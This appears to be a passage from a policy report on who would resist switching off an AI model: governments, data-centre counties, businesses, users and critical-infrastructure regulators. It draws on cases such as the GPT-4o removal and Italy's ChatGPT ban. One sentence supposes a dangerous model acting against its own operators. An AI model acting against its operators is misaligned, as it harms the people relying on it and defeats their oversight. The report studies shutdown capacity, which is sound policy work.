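Taiwan and South Korea earn money from AI by selling chips. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025 and a larger share of Taiwan's. Both governments get revenue from these sales by taxing the companies and their workers, and Taiwan's also owns about 6% of TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. Withdrawing one American model would hardly affect them, because its rivals run on much the same chips. A ban on a whole class of models could reduce demand for chips and seriously damage both economies. Neither government could veto an American order, though they could press Washington to narrow it.

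### Plans for public shareholdings

Governments may soon have a more direct stake in AI companies. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants the company had been due to receive. In July 2026 OpenAI suggested giving the public 5% of the company. Hill and Menke describe a wider proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each hand over 5%. Hill and Menke value these shares at about $800 billion.

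A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would add little to federal revenue. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake was worth $42.6 billion, or 0.8% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. The government could also sell the shares only once. The stake in all six companies would raise more. Hill and Menke estimate that the government would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if it sold a tenth of the shares every year and the price rose by 10% a year. That averages $140 billion a year, or under 3% of receipts in 2025.

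Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed paying for a fund with a 50% tax on AI companies' shares. This would leave the government with far more to lose if AI systems were withdrawn. Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have also called for funds that hold AI shares.

Hill and Menke want the government to borrow $200 billion a month for ten years and buy index funds. They expect to have $21 trillion left after repaying the loans, but they appear to have ignored the interest. They assume a return of 5.5% a year after interest, which would leave a surplus closer to $8 trillion. One advantage of their plan is that the fund, like ordinary savers' index funds, would lose little if a single model were withdrawn.

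The US government could also take a stake in Nvidia. *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, unnamed White House officials told Semafor that people should take Trump's talk of a government stake seriously. Nobody had proposed a specific stake, and Trump had not raised the idea with the company. A stake of the same percentage as the government's stake in Intel would be worth at least $300 billion, about seven times as much as 5% of OpenAI in March.

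### Does owning a developer make it easier to switch off its model?

A government that owns a company might find it easier to stop what the company is doing. It could appoint directors, read internal safety reports and order a withdrawal without passing a law or fighting in court. It could also accept losses that private shareholders would resist. This is a sensible argument for majority ownership, but none of the stakes proposed for OpenAI or discussed for Nvidia comes close to a majority. The government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Trump used his power as president to get what he wanted from Nvidia, without an ownership stake.

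Governments can also get control without a share of the profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions. Within months, officials who wanted to protect jobs threatened to use that veto, and U.S. Steel dropped a plan to halt work at an Illinois plant. A government with similar rights over an AI developer might use them to keep a model running.

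A small stake adds less to the government's financial interest in a profitable AI company than it might seem. The US federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. If OpenAI made $100 in taxable profit and paid the remaining $79 to shareholders, a 5% stake would give the government about $4 on top of its $21 in tax. Most of its financial interest in the company's success would therefore exist without the shares. But a developer that makes no profit pays none of this tax, and its shares can still be worth a great deal.

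Shares may affect officials more than taxes do, because everyone can see their price. If a withdrawal halved OpenAI's March value, the government's 5% stake would lose $21.3 billion. Preventing a catastrophe would be well worth that loss, but newspapers could report the loss the next morning. The political damage would be greater if the fund paid every citizen a yearly dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does for its residents, because each citizen would notice a smaller payment.

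Lawmakers could limit this conflict by giving an agency whose budget doesn't depend on the fund the power to withdraw models. They could also save the income, as Norway does, instead of spending it on each year's public services. A state with a reserve of tobacco money could have waited in April 2003 to see whether Philip Morris was bluffing.

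## Do data centres tie local communities to AI?

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, gets almost half its local taxes from data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. It has more than 250 of them. If local governments would fight to keep AI systems running, Loudoun's should be among the first.

### What Loudoun earns and what it buys

Data centres brought Loudoun County, Virginia, $150 million in 2015 and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) gives an expected $1.3 billion for 2026. Slides from a local civic group, *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), put data centre revenue at 45% of local taxes in the current budget and 69% of the year's increase. Other recent figures for the share range from almost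 40% to about 50%, probably because people count different kinds of revenue.

According to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, the money has helped build 32 schools and let the county cut its property tax rate by 48 cents per $100 of value over 13 years. It also helped pay for a $102 million recreation centre.

Loudoun now taxes real estate at 0.805% of its assessed value and data centre equipment at 4.15%, according to Blue Ridge Leader. To see what households would pay without data centres, one needs the value of everything else. Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* gives the county's 2025 tax base as $170.5 billion, including $42.3 billion of data centres. Real estate values rose 12% in 2026, and commercial and industrial property rose 31%. If data centres also rose 31%, the total is now about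 $191 billion and their part of it about $55 billion. The remaining $136 billion of property would have to bring in the missing money:

$1.3 billion ÷ $136 billion ≈ 0.96%.

The tax rate would therefore rise from 0.805% to about 1.76%. The owner of an $800,000 house would pay roughly $14,100 a year instead of $6,440.

This assumes that the county would keep spending as much and raise no other tax. Official estimates are lower. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* includes a passage, which appears to come from the county, saying the rate would likely exceed 1%. But a 1% rate would replace only about a fifth of the money, so the county would also have to cut spending heavily. Some years ago Rizer, a county official, told WUSA9 that the rate would be about 1.43%.

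County leaders have noticed the risk. "We've become addicted to the data centers for their tax revenues," said Juli Briskman, an elected supervisor. In 2023 the board created a fund to protect the budget from swings in this revenue. The proposed budget for fiscal year 2026, described in Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*, added $47.7 million to the fund, enough to replace about two weeks of data centre taxes at the 2026 level. According to Loudoun Coalition, the county now aims to keep its dependence from rising further.

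### Many builders, few operators

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), reports that a typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build and employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction. About 50 people then run it, half of them contractors. JLARC attributed 74,000 Virginia jobs to the industry, including jobs at suppliers and in shops where workers spend their wages. Of these, 59,000 came from construction.

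More recent figures show job growth from a low base. Operators reported 9,395 jobs of their own in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Nobody checked these figures independently. Virginia's sales tax exemption for their equipment saved operators $1.9 billion that year, twice as much as two years earlier and about $207,000 for every job.

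The department still calculates a net gain for Virginia. It expects two years of investment to bring in $5.3 billion in taxes, against $3.2 billion in exemptions. But $3.6 billion of the taxes goes to local governments and only $1.7 billion to the state. In 2023 the state bore about 74% of the exemption's cost. If that share has not changed, the state loses roughly $0.7 billion and the localities gain $2.8 billion.

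This helps explain why state senator Louise Lucas led an attempt to end the exemption in 2026 while counties with data centres had reason to keep it. The dispute forced the legislature into an extended session. Davis reports in *How Will a Shaken Democratic Majority Deal with Data Centers?* that the building trades sided with the industry. They are probably its best-organised local allies, but they need companies to keep building, so withdrawing one model would matter to them only if it led investors to cancel projects.

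### Thirty-year debts and five-year chips

Companies usually replace data centre computers about every five years, although some now keep them longer. Equipment loses value as it ages, so it brings in less tax until the owner replaces it. JLARC compared Virginia counties and found that they would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from a data centre with $150 million of equipment, depending on tax rates and how quickly each county writes down the equipment's value. Even a county with high rates keeps its revenue only if the owner keeps buying new machines.

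Localities make much longer commitments. Loudoun plans to spend $4.25 billion on roads, schools and other projects over six years, and to borrow $2.37 billion of it. Counties often take decades to repay such debts, and a new school needs teachers whether or not nearby data centres are running. Loudoun has reduced this risk a little by funding more projects from current taxes, since it can stop that spending in a bad year.

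A tax abatement, in which a locality gives up part of a company's taxes to attract it, also takes years to pay off. Abilene, Texas, granted one to a huge AI campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for Abilene, but that the Texas Tribune found running the campus would take about 100 people. If the campus closed early, the city would already have given up the taxes and would miss much of what it expected in return.

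Power lines and power stations last for decades too, and JLARC warns that other customers would have to pay for them if several large data centres closed. Households far from any data centre could therefore lose money from a general halt to AI. Texas now makes large new users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, which leaves less for other customers to cover.

### Why Loudoun isn't a coal town

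A coal mine supported its town mainly through wages. American mines employed more than 800,000 people in the early 1920s, and in many Appalachian towns most families had someone working at the mine or in a business that served miners. Sons followed their fathers into the mines, and unions could bring out thousands of people to march or vote. When a mine closed, a family could lose its income, the value of its house and its reason for living there in the same year.

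Data centres benefit Loudoun County mostly through taxes rather than jobs. The county has more than 400,000 residents and 53 million square feet of data centres, which would employ about 10,600 people at JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet. It collects about $123,000 in data centre taxes per worker, more than the roughly $100,000 these workers earn on average.

Nearly everyone in the area benefits from the industry through lower taxes, but few people think of themselves as beneficiaries. Homeowners see their tax bills and have no reason to picture how much higher they would be without the data centres. Some residents do make the connection, and at a town hall meeting in July they wore shirts saying they supported data centres because they liked lower taxes and excellent schools. But Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports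 that Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year if that would stop the data centres, an offer few miners are likely to have made to close their mine.

Her offer covers only about a fifth of the increase calculated above for an $800,000 house. If bills rose by $7,600, far more people would defend the industry, and they could vote out the supervisors. But they would probably organise only after the bills arrived, whereas a miner knew at once what a closure meant. Budget officials and supervisors see the danger early, and although they are few, they have direct access to state politicians.

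Loudoun is also exceptional. In neighbouring Prince William County, Virginia's second-largest data centre market, data centres provided 7% of local tax revenue when they provided 31% of Loudoun's. Prince William has since raised its tax on computer equipment from 4.15% to 4.50% while cutting the rate for homeowners, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. Its supervisors seem to think data centre companies need the county enough to pay more.

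### The revolt against new buildings

Many communities don't want the money. Residents object to noise, water use, gas-fired generators and higher electricity bills. In November 2026, voters approved nearly every local limit on data centres. At least two Maryland counties had already passed moratoriums, which temporarily halt new projects. Loudoun's supervisors took up the idea in September, although county staff advised them to take no action, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun supervisors to discuss possible data center moratorium Tuesday*.

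Texas imposed a much broader pause on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main electricity grid and halted approvals until the audit was finished. More than 1,800 projects were awaiting connections, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Their requests totalled 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The most Texas had ever used at once was 91 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places but build in only one of them.

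The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its planning study for projects of 75 megawatts or more. It also barred new data centres and cryptocurrency mines classed as large loads from drawing power until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. A separate inquiry asked planned computing sites of 25 megawatts or more about their water, tax breaks and effects on neighbours. The order did not switch off any data centre already running. It probably also exempted sites that make all their own power and those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

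On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres as well. Campaigners found that some were still being approved, and the regulator said it then suspended them. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after ERCOT had collected its information but before anyone had seen the findings. The first new permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

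The pause on grid connections depended on the full audit, which ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their answers. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January.

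The pause in Texas shows that a state can delay a very large industry for months despite the jobs and taxes on offer. But like the local ballot measures, it affected only new projects, so it is weak evidence about withdrawal.

### When switching off a model would cost a county money

A county taxes a data centre's building and machines, whichever model the machines run. If OpenAI had to withdraw its main model, the same chips could run an older model or another company's, and the owner would owe the same tax. Virginia counties also value business equipment as of 1 January, so a model withdrawn in March would hardly affect that year's bill even if the machines sat idle. The table shows how the effect would grow with the size of the withdrawal.

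| What stops | What happens to the data centres | Effect on local revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One model, for a week | The chips do other work or wait | Almost none |
| One developer's main model, for good | Other companies probably rent the chips, but a site built for that developer may lose its tenant | Small in most places, serious in a town with one large tenant |
| A whole class of models | Permitted models and other services use some of the capacity, and owners buy fewer new machines | A decline over several years |
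| All AI computing | AI sites go idle, while sites for email, websites and data storage keep running | Severe wherever AI is the main use |

Abilene is more exposed than Loudoun to the loss of a single developer. Its campus serves one main customer, OpenAI. If OpenAI could no longer pay, Oracle would have to find another company that wanted hundreds of megawatts of computing. That might take weeks in a strong market, but Oracle might not find one at all during a crash or after a government had withdrawn every leading model.

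Loudoun's data centres grew up around ordinary internet services, long before chatbots. JLARC notes that such services often need to be near their customers, while companies can train AI models in remote places where land and power are easier to find. Loudoun may therefore depend less on AI than a small town with one new campus, even though it is the county that depends most on data centres. It is unclear how much of Loudoun's computing now goes to AI, and the county's losses from a general halt would depend largely on that share.

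Even a general halt would reduce local tax revenue slowly, as machines aged and owners didn't replace them. Bond investors would react sooner, because they care about revenue many years ahead. A county planning to borrow that month could have its bond sale delayed, as California did in 2003 because of doubts about Philip Morris. Its officials would then have a reason to call the governor before the county had lost any tax revenue.

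## Which employers, businesses and users would fight to keep a model?

A county earns the same tax from a data centre whichever model runs there. But people and businesses that use a particular model notice within minutes when it stops, so they would probably be the first to complain. How hard they would fight depends largely on whether another model can do the same work.

A business that can move to a rival model has little reason to defend the one it uses now, and much more reason to oppose a halt to every model of that kind. Suppose a company makes $10 million a year in profit from legal drafting software that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Moving to another model would cost $300,000 in testing and lose customers worth $200,000 in the first year. The company could justify spending at most $500,000 that year to keep Claude available, but up to $10 million to keep at least one good model available.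 Even $500,000 is probably too high if competitors also use Claude, because the company could leave the spending to them (Olson's free-rider problem).

The table applies this reasoning to four groups. The switching costs are rough judgements.

| Who depends on the model | Substitutes | Switching cost | Political means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that sell a product built on it | Another developer's model, or their own | Testing, some lost quality, some lost customers | Contract claims, complaints from their customers |
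| Firms that use it in their operations | Another model, older software or staff | Testing each process, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous | Trade associations, warnings about essential services |
| Employers that cut staff because of it | Another model, or new and rehired workers | Low if another model will do, otherwise wages and months of training | Lobbying, slow compliance |
| Individual users | Another chatbot, or none | Usually minutes, but much more for people attached to one model | Petitions, cancelled subscriptions, getting round a ban |

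### What adoption figures leave out

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. Large firms use it more, so the share rises from 18% to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

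The consultancy McKinsey reports far higher figures. Of the 1,719 people it surveyed in May and June, 89% worked for organisations that regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, compared with 22% at smaller ones. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that large, whereas most American businesses are small.

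Neither survey's adoption figures measure dependence. A bakery that writes its advertisements with ChatGPT counts as a user, and so does an insurer that couldn't process claims without it. McKinsey's findings on earnings suggest that heavy dependence is still uncommon, since only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings, and about 6% with a large one. But earnings are an imperfect guide, because a hospital could rely on a system that makes it no money.

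McKinsey also found that 32% of organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Programs built this way would keep running if the coding tool disappeared, but the organisation might have nobody who could repair them.

### Software companies that can change supplier

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and companies that sell legal software built on Claude had to consider replacing it. Most could use several models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026). The chief executive of August, one of the vendors, said the company could switch without interrupting its service. Scott Stevenson of Spellbook, who thought Claude was probably the best model for legal work, expected switching to cause some disruption and possibly lower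 quality. FTI Technology was prepared to move worried clients to an OpenAI model.

August's chief executive criticised the government for pushing the industry towards "inferior tools", and another vendor, Filevine, was discussing the consequences with federal agencies. But none of the executives described a campaign to protect Anthropic, which is what the rule predicts. This is a fairly weak test, because the designation covered only work on defence contracts, so the vendors could keep using Claude for other customers. They also had a commercial reason to assure customers that switching would be easy.

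Cursor is a tool that lets programmers choose among AI models to help write code. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex, which the research firm IDC expected to benefit.

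Cursor had alternatives. It had spent months training a model jointly with SpaceX's AI business, according to Fortune (2026). Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, as IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains. This would be less convenient for them, and Cursor would lose its contractual access to future OpenAI models.

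The purchase also changed which model Cursor has reason to defend. An independent Cursor might not have cared which developer survived. Its owner now develops models too, so an order to withdraw them would hurt the owner through both the models and the tool that sells them. The rule therefore becomes less reliable as AI developers buy their customers or build competing products.

Switching also takes time. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, gives the usual notice before a model's retirement as six months at OpenAI and 60 days at Anthropic, but as little as two weeks for preview models. Cursor got 76 days' notice. An emergency withdrawal might give a business a few hours, and a substitute that would work well after two months of testing may work poorly if adopted immediately. Even a company that could switch would therefore have reason to ask for a delay.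 Officials might struggle to tell whether it needed the time to test a replacement or hoped the order would be forgotten.

### What happens during an outage

Outages are the closest thing to a regular test of how businesses cope without a model. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, covers January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 incidents at Anthropic that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, totalling 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Incidents averaged about 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 at OpenAI. Businesses that run on these models have already come through hundreds of short interruptions, although an incident may not stop the whole service.

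A rival model helps only if it is working. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at once for about an hour and a half, going by the times in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026). Tauschek raises the possibility that customers and software switching from one failed service overloaded the others. The same could happen if a government withdrew a very popular model. He advises companies to test a backup on their real work beforehand and keep an active contract with its supplier.

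Stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages, according to Singapore Management University. This suggests that some investors rely on the chatbot for their work, but the outages lasted only a few hours and most trading continued.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to manage without chatbots for four working days. They postponed some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower quality in the rest. A junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But two people who turned to colleagues found them more helpful than a chatbot, and some felt that the work was more their own. Six of the ten were students, and all of them knew the experiment would soon end, so they could leave difficult tasks until it was over. An office could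 also postpone difficult tasks during a short withdrawal, but not during a permanent one.

These studies are about individuals or markets. There is little evidence on how whole companies cope without their model. *When the Model Retires* notes that investors treat dependence on one supplier as a risk to a company's value without measuring it.

### Employers that have already cut staff

An employer that has replaced its staff with AI should have more to lose than one that merely gave them a new tool, because the people who knew the work have gone. Fairly few employers have done this so far. American companies attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, about 4.5% of all layoffs, according to The Washington Times (2026). TechSpot reports that only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced staff while adopting AI. The number may grow, since 39%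 of McKinsey's respondents expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. However, the share who expected cuts in 2025 was about double the share who reported them a year later.

Some employers have already reversed job cuts. The staffing company Robert Half found that about 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 32% of organisations with AI-related layoffs had brought staff back, according to Fair Play Talks. Careerminds, which sells services to companies making layoffs, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, and 68% said their organisation had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles it cut because of AI (HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*). All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and their results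 differ too much to give a reliable rate.

Rehiring suggests that the AI was not doing the job well enough, so these employers would have little reason to fight for it. The strongest opponents of withdrawal are probably employers that did not need to rehire, and these surveys provide little information about them. Rehiring would also be much harder after a sudden general withdrawal. An employer that regrets its layoffs can recruit for months while the AI keeps running, but in an emergency it would need people immediately and would have to compete with other employers for them.

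The savings may be smaller than employers hoped. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% reported workforce reductions, but Angelo (2026) writes that these reductions did not correlate with higher returns. An executive who promised shareholders large savings might defend the system anyway to avoid admitting a mistake. But a call centre that replaced 200 people with Claude needs a capable model more than Claude in particular, so it would oppose a withdrawal mainly if no good model was left.

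### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban about four weeks later after OpenAI responded to them. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to estimate what programmers lose without a chatbot. They compared how Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, changed with how it changed in neighbouring countries over the same days, so that anything affecting all the countries equally would cancel out.

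*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported early results suggesting that Italy's ban on ChatGPT disrupted programmers' work sharply but briefly. The study covered more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop lasted two business days, and broader measures of output showed no significant change. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, so the programmers may have lost time getting round the ban.

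The replacement study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached a different conclusion. It covered over 36,000 programmers, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian programmers closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. About 23% of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised this share by roughly two percentage points. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023 and beginners failed to notice.

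*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban, and estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. In its data, beginners gained the most productivity from having access, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. The few days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied may be too short to detect a loss in work that takes weeks, but the two studies also used different measures and comparison countries. Neither result supports the early estimate of a 50% loss.

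Investors expected more damage than any later study of programmers found. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI lost about 9% relative to those with low exposure. Some investors may have feared that Italy would restrict other AI products too.

Italian programmers complained online, but they had easier options than a political fight, which fits the rule about substitutes. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, and a VPN could restore access to ChatGPT, although many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks. The size of the losses is mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT was then only a few months old. By mid-2026, about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents were scaling up coding agents, which do far more of a programmer's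 work.

### Why users saved GPT-4o only once

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and preferred the old model's warmth. OpenAI had little reason to resist, because it could easily restore the model and the people complaining could cancel their subscriptions.

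By January 2026 OpenAI had spent months removing the reasons for the protest by adjusting newer models' personalities and letting users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o by then, but that figure probably understates the opposition, because only paying subscribers had the choice. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the paying ones. That would still be a small group, and OpenAI could afford to lose some of them.

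The users were better organised the second time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they planned demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities, and the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking its promises and giving too little notice in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). But software developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's API, a connection that lets other programs use a model, and some users began building their own versions of the chatbot, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users who could do this had less need for the campaign to succeed.

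An emergency withdrawal would be more like the August 2025 withdrawal than the February 2026 one. It would come suddenly, while the model was still popular, and the developer would have to close the API too, so many users would have reason to protest. But if the model really was dangerous, giving in could harm the developer far more than it harmed OpenAI.

### People the withdrawal would harm

Some people would have good reason to object to a model's withdrawal. PiunikaWeb mentions users who had built accessibility tools around GPT-4o. A blind person who uses a model to read letters could lose some independence without it. A clinic that uses a model to check for dangerous drug combinations might miss one on the first day after it is withdrawn. Nobody seems to have measured how often such harm occurs, but officials should weigh it against the harm the model might do if it stayed in use.

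Keeping the model running only for clinics would help if the danger came from public misuse. It would be a bad idea if the model might act against its operators, because the clinics' copies could do so too. Clinics would then need a fallback, which a good shutdown plan would already list.

Companies with money at stake may also feature patients and disabled users prominently in their campaigns. Officials could respond by offering these groups a safe substitute and paying for the switch.

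## Does critical-infrastructure status make AI providers harder to switch off?

By early December 2026, British and European regulators had designated the largest cloud companies as critical to finance, but had not designated any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When a government designates a company or facility, it formally names it as one whose failure would damage essential services, then gives it special duties, special help or both. If OpenAI received this status, officials might hesitate to stop its models suddenly, because keeping them running would be official policy. But its customers might also have to prepare for losing access to the models.

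### Help for data centres, and duties

In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside power and water. It gave operators a dedicated team of officials, closer contact with the security agencies and a promise of coordinated help in an emergency, but imposed no new legal obligations on them.

On 28 October 2026, the government also offered data centres the chance of faster access to grid power through its Data Centre Covenant, described in Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Those that ministers judge "strategic" could move up the queue if they pass five tests, one of which includes providing secure computing for the National Health Service and other public services. Ministers have not yet settled what "strategic" means.

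Support of this kind goes to buildings, so it does little to protect any particular model. But once the NHS runs a model in one of those buildings, health officials will care which model it is.

The duties come from separate laws. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres above a certain size an essential service overseen by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as one megawatt, or ten for a company that runs a data centre only for itself. Organisations covered by the Bill would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Bill was not yet law and that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December.

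### Who can order a service to stop?

| Regime | Cloud providers | Model developers | Power to stop a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical national infrastructure | Their data centres | No | None comes with the label |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes | Possibly, as critical suppliers | No general power to halt an AI model |
| UK critical third parties to finance | Four companies | No specialist developer so far | Yes, as a last resort, for services to financial firms |
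| EU critical providers under DORA | Yes | No specialist developer so far | Indirect, by making financial firms suspend their use |
| United States | Bank regulators can examine their work for banks | The same, if they do such work | None comes with critical-infrastructure status |

The British regime for finance is the most developed of these. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Treasury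 expects the list to stay short. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

Regulators may already be able to oversee some AI models indirectly, through cloud providers. For example, a bank can rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. But oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, which might not include the AI services.

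The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, is almost entirely about keeping services running, but the underlying law, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, also lets regulators direct a designated company to take or refrain from specific actions. If the company breaks the rules, regulators can ultimately ban it from serving financial firms. An order under this regime would still leave the company's AI model running for customers outside finance.

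Under the EU's financial resilience law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three EU authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). There were still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The authorities can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company ignores a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks and insurers suspend their use of its service or end their contracts.

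The British government has declined to take a general power to stop AI. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". It also argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is reasonable when the danger is criminals abroad misusing the model, but much weaker when the model runs part of a British hospital or power network and might damage it.

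Instead, the government proposed a narrower amendment in October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later regulations will supply the details. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the power is much broader. If an energy company used an AI model, she writes, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers, and ministers could inspect the developer, require tests and punish refusal. She worries that developers would keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research that they had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States.

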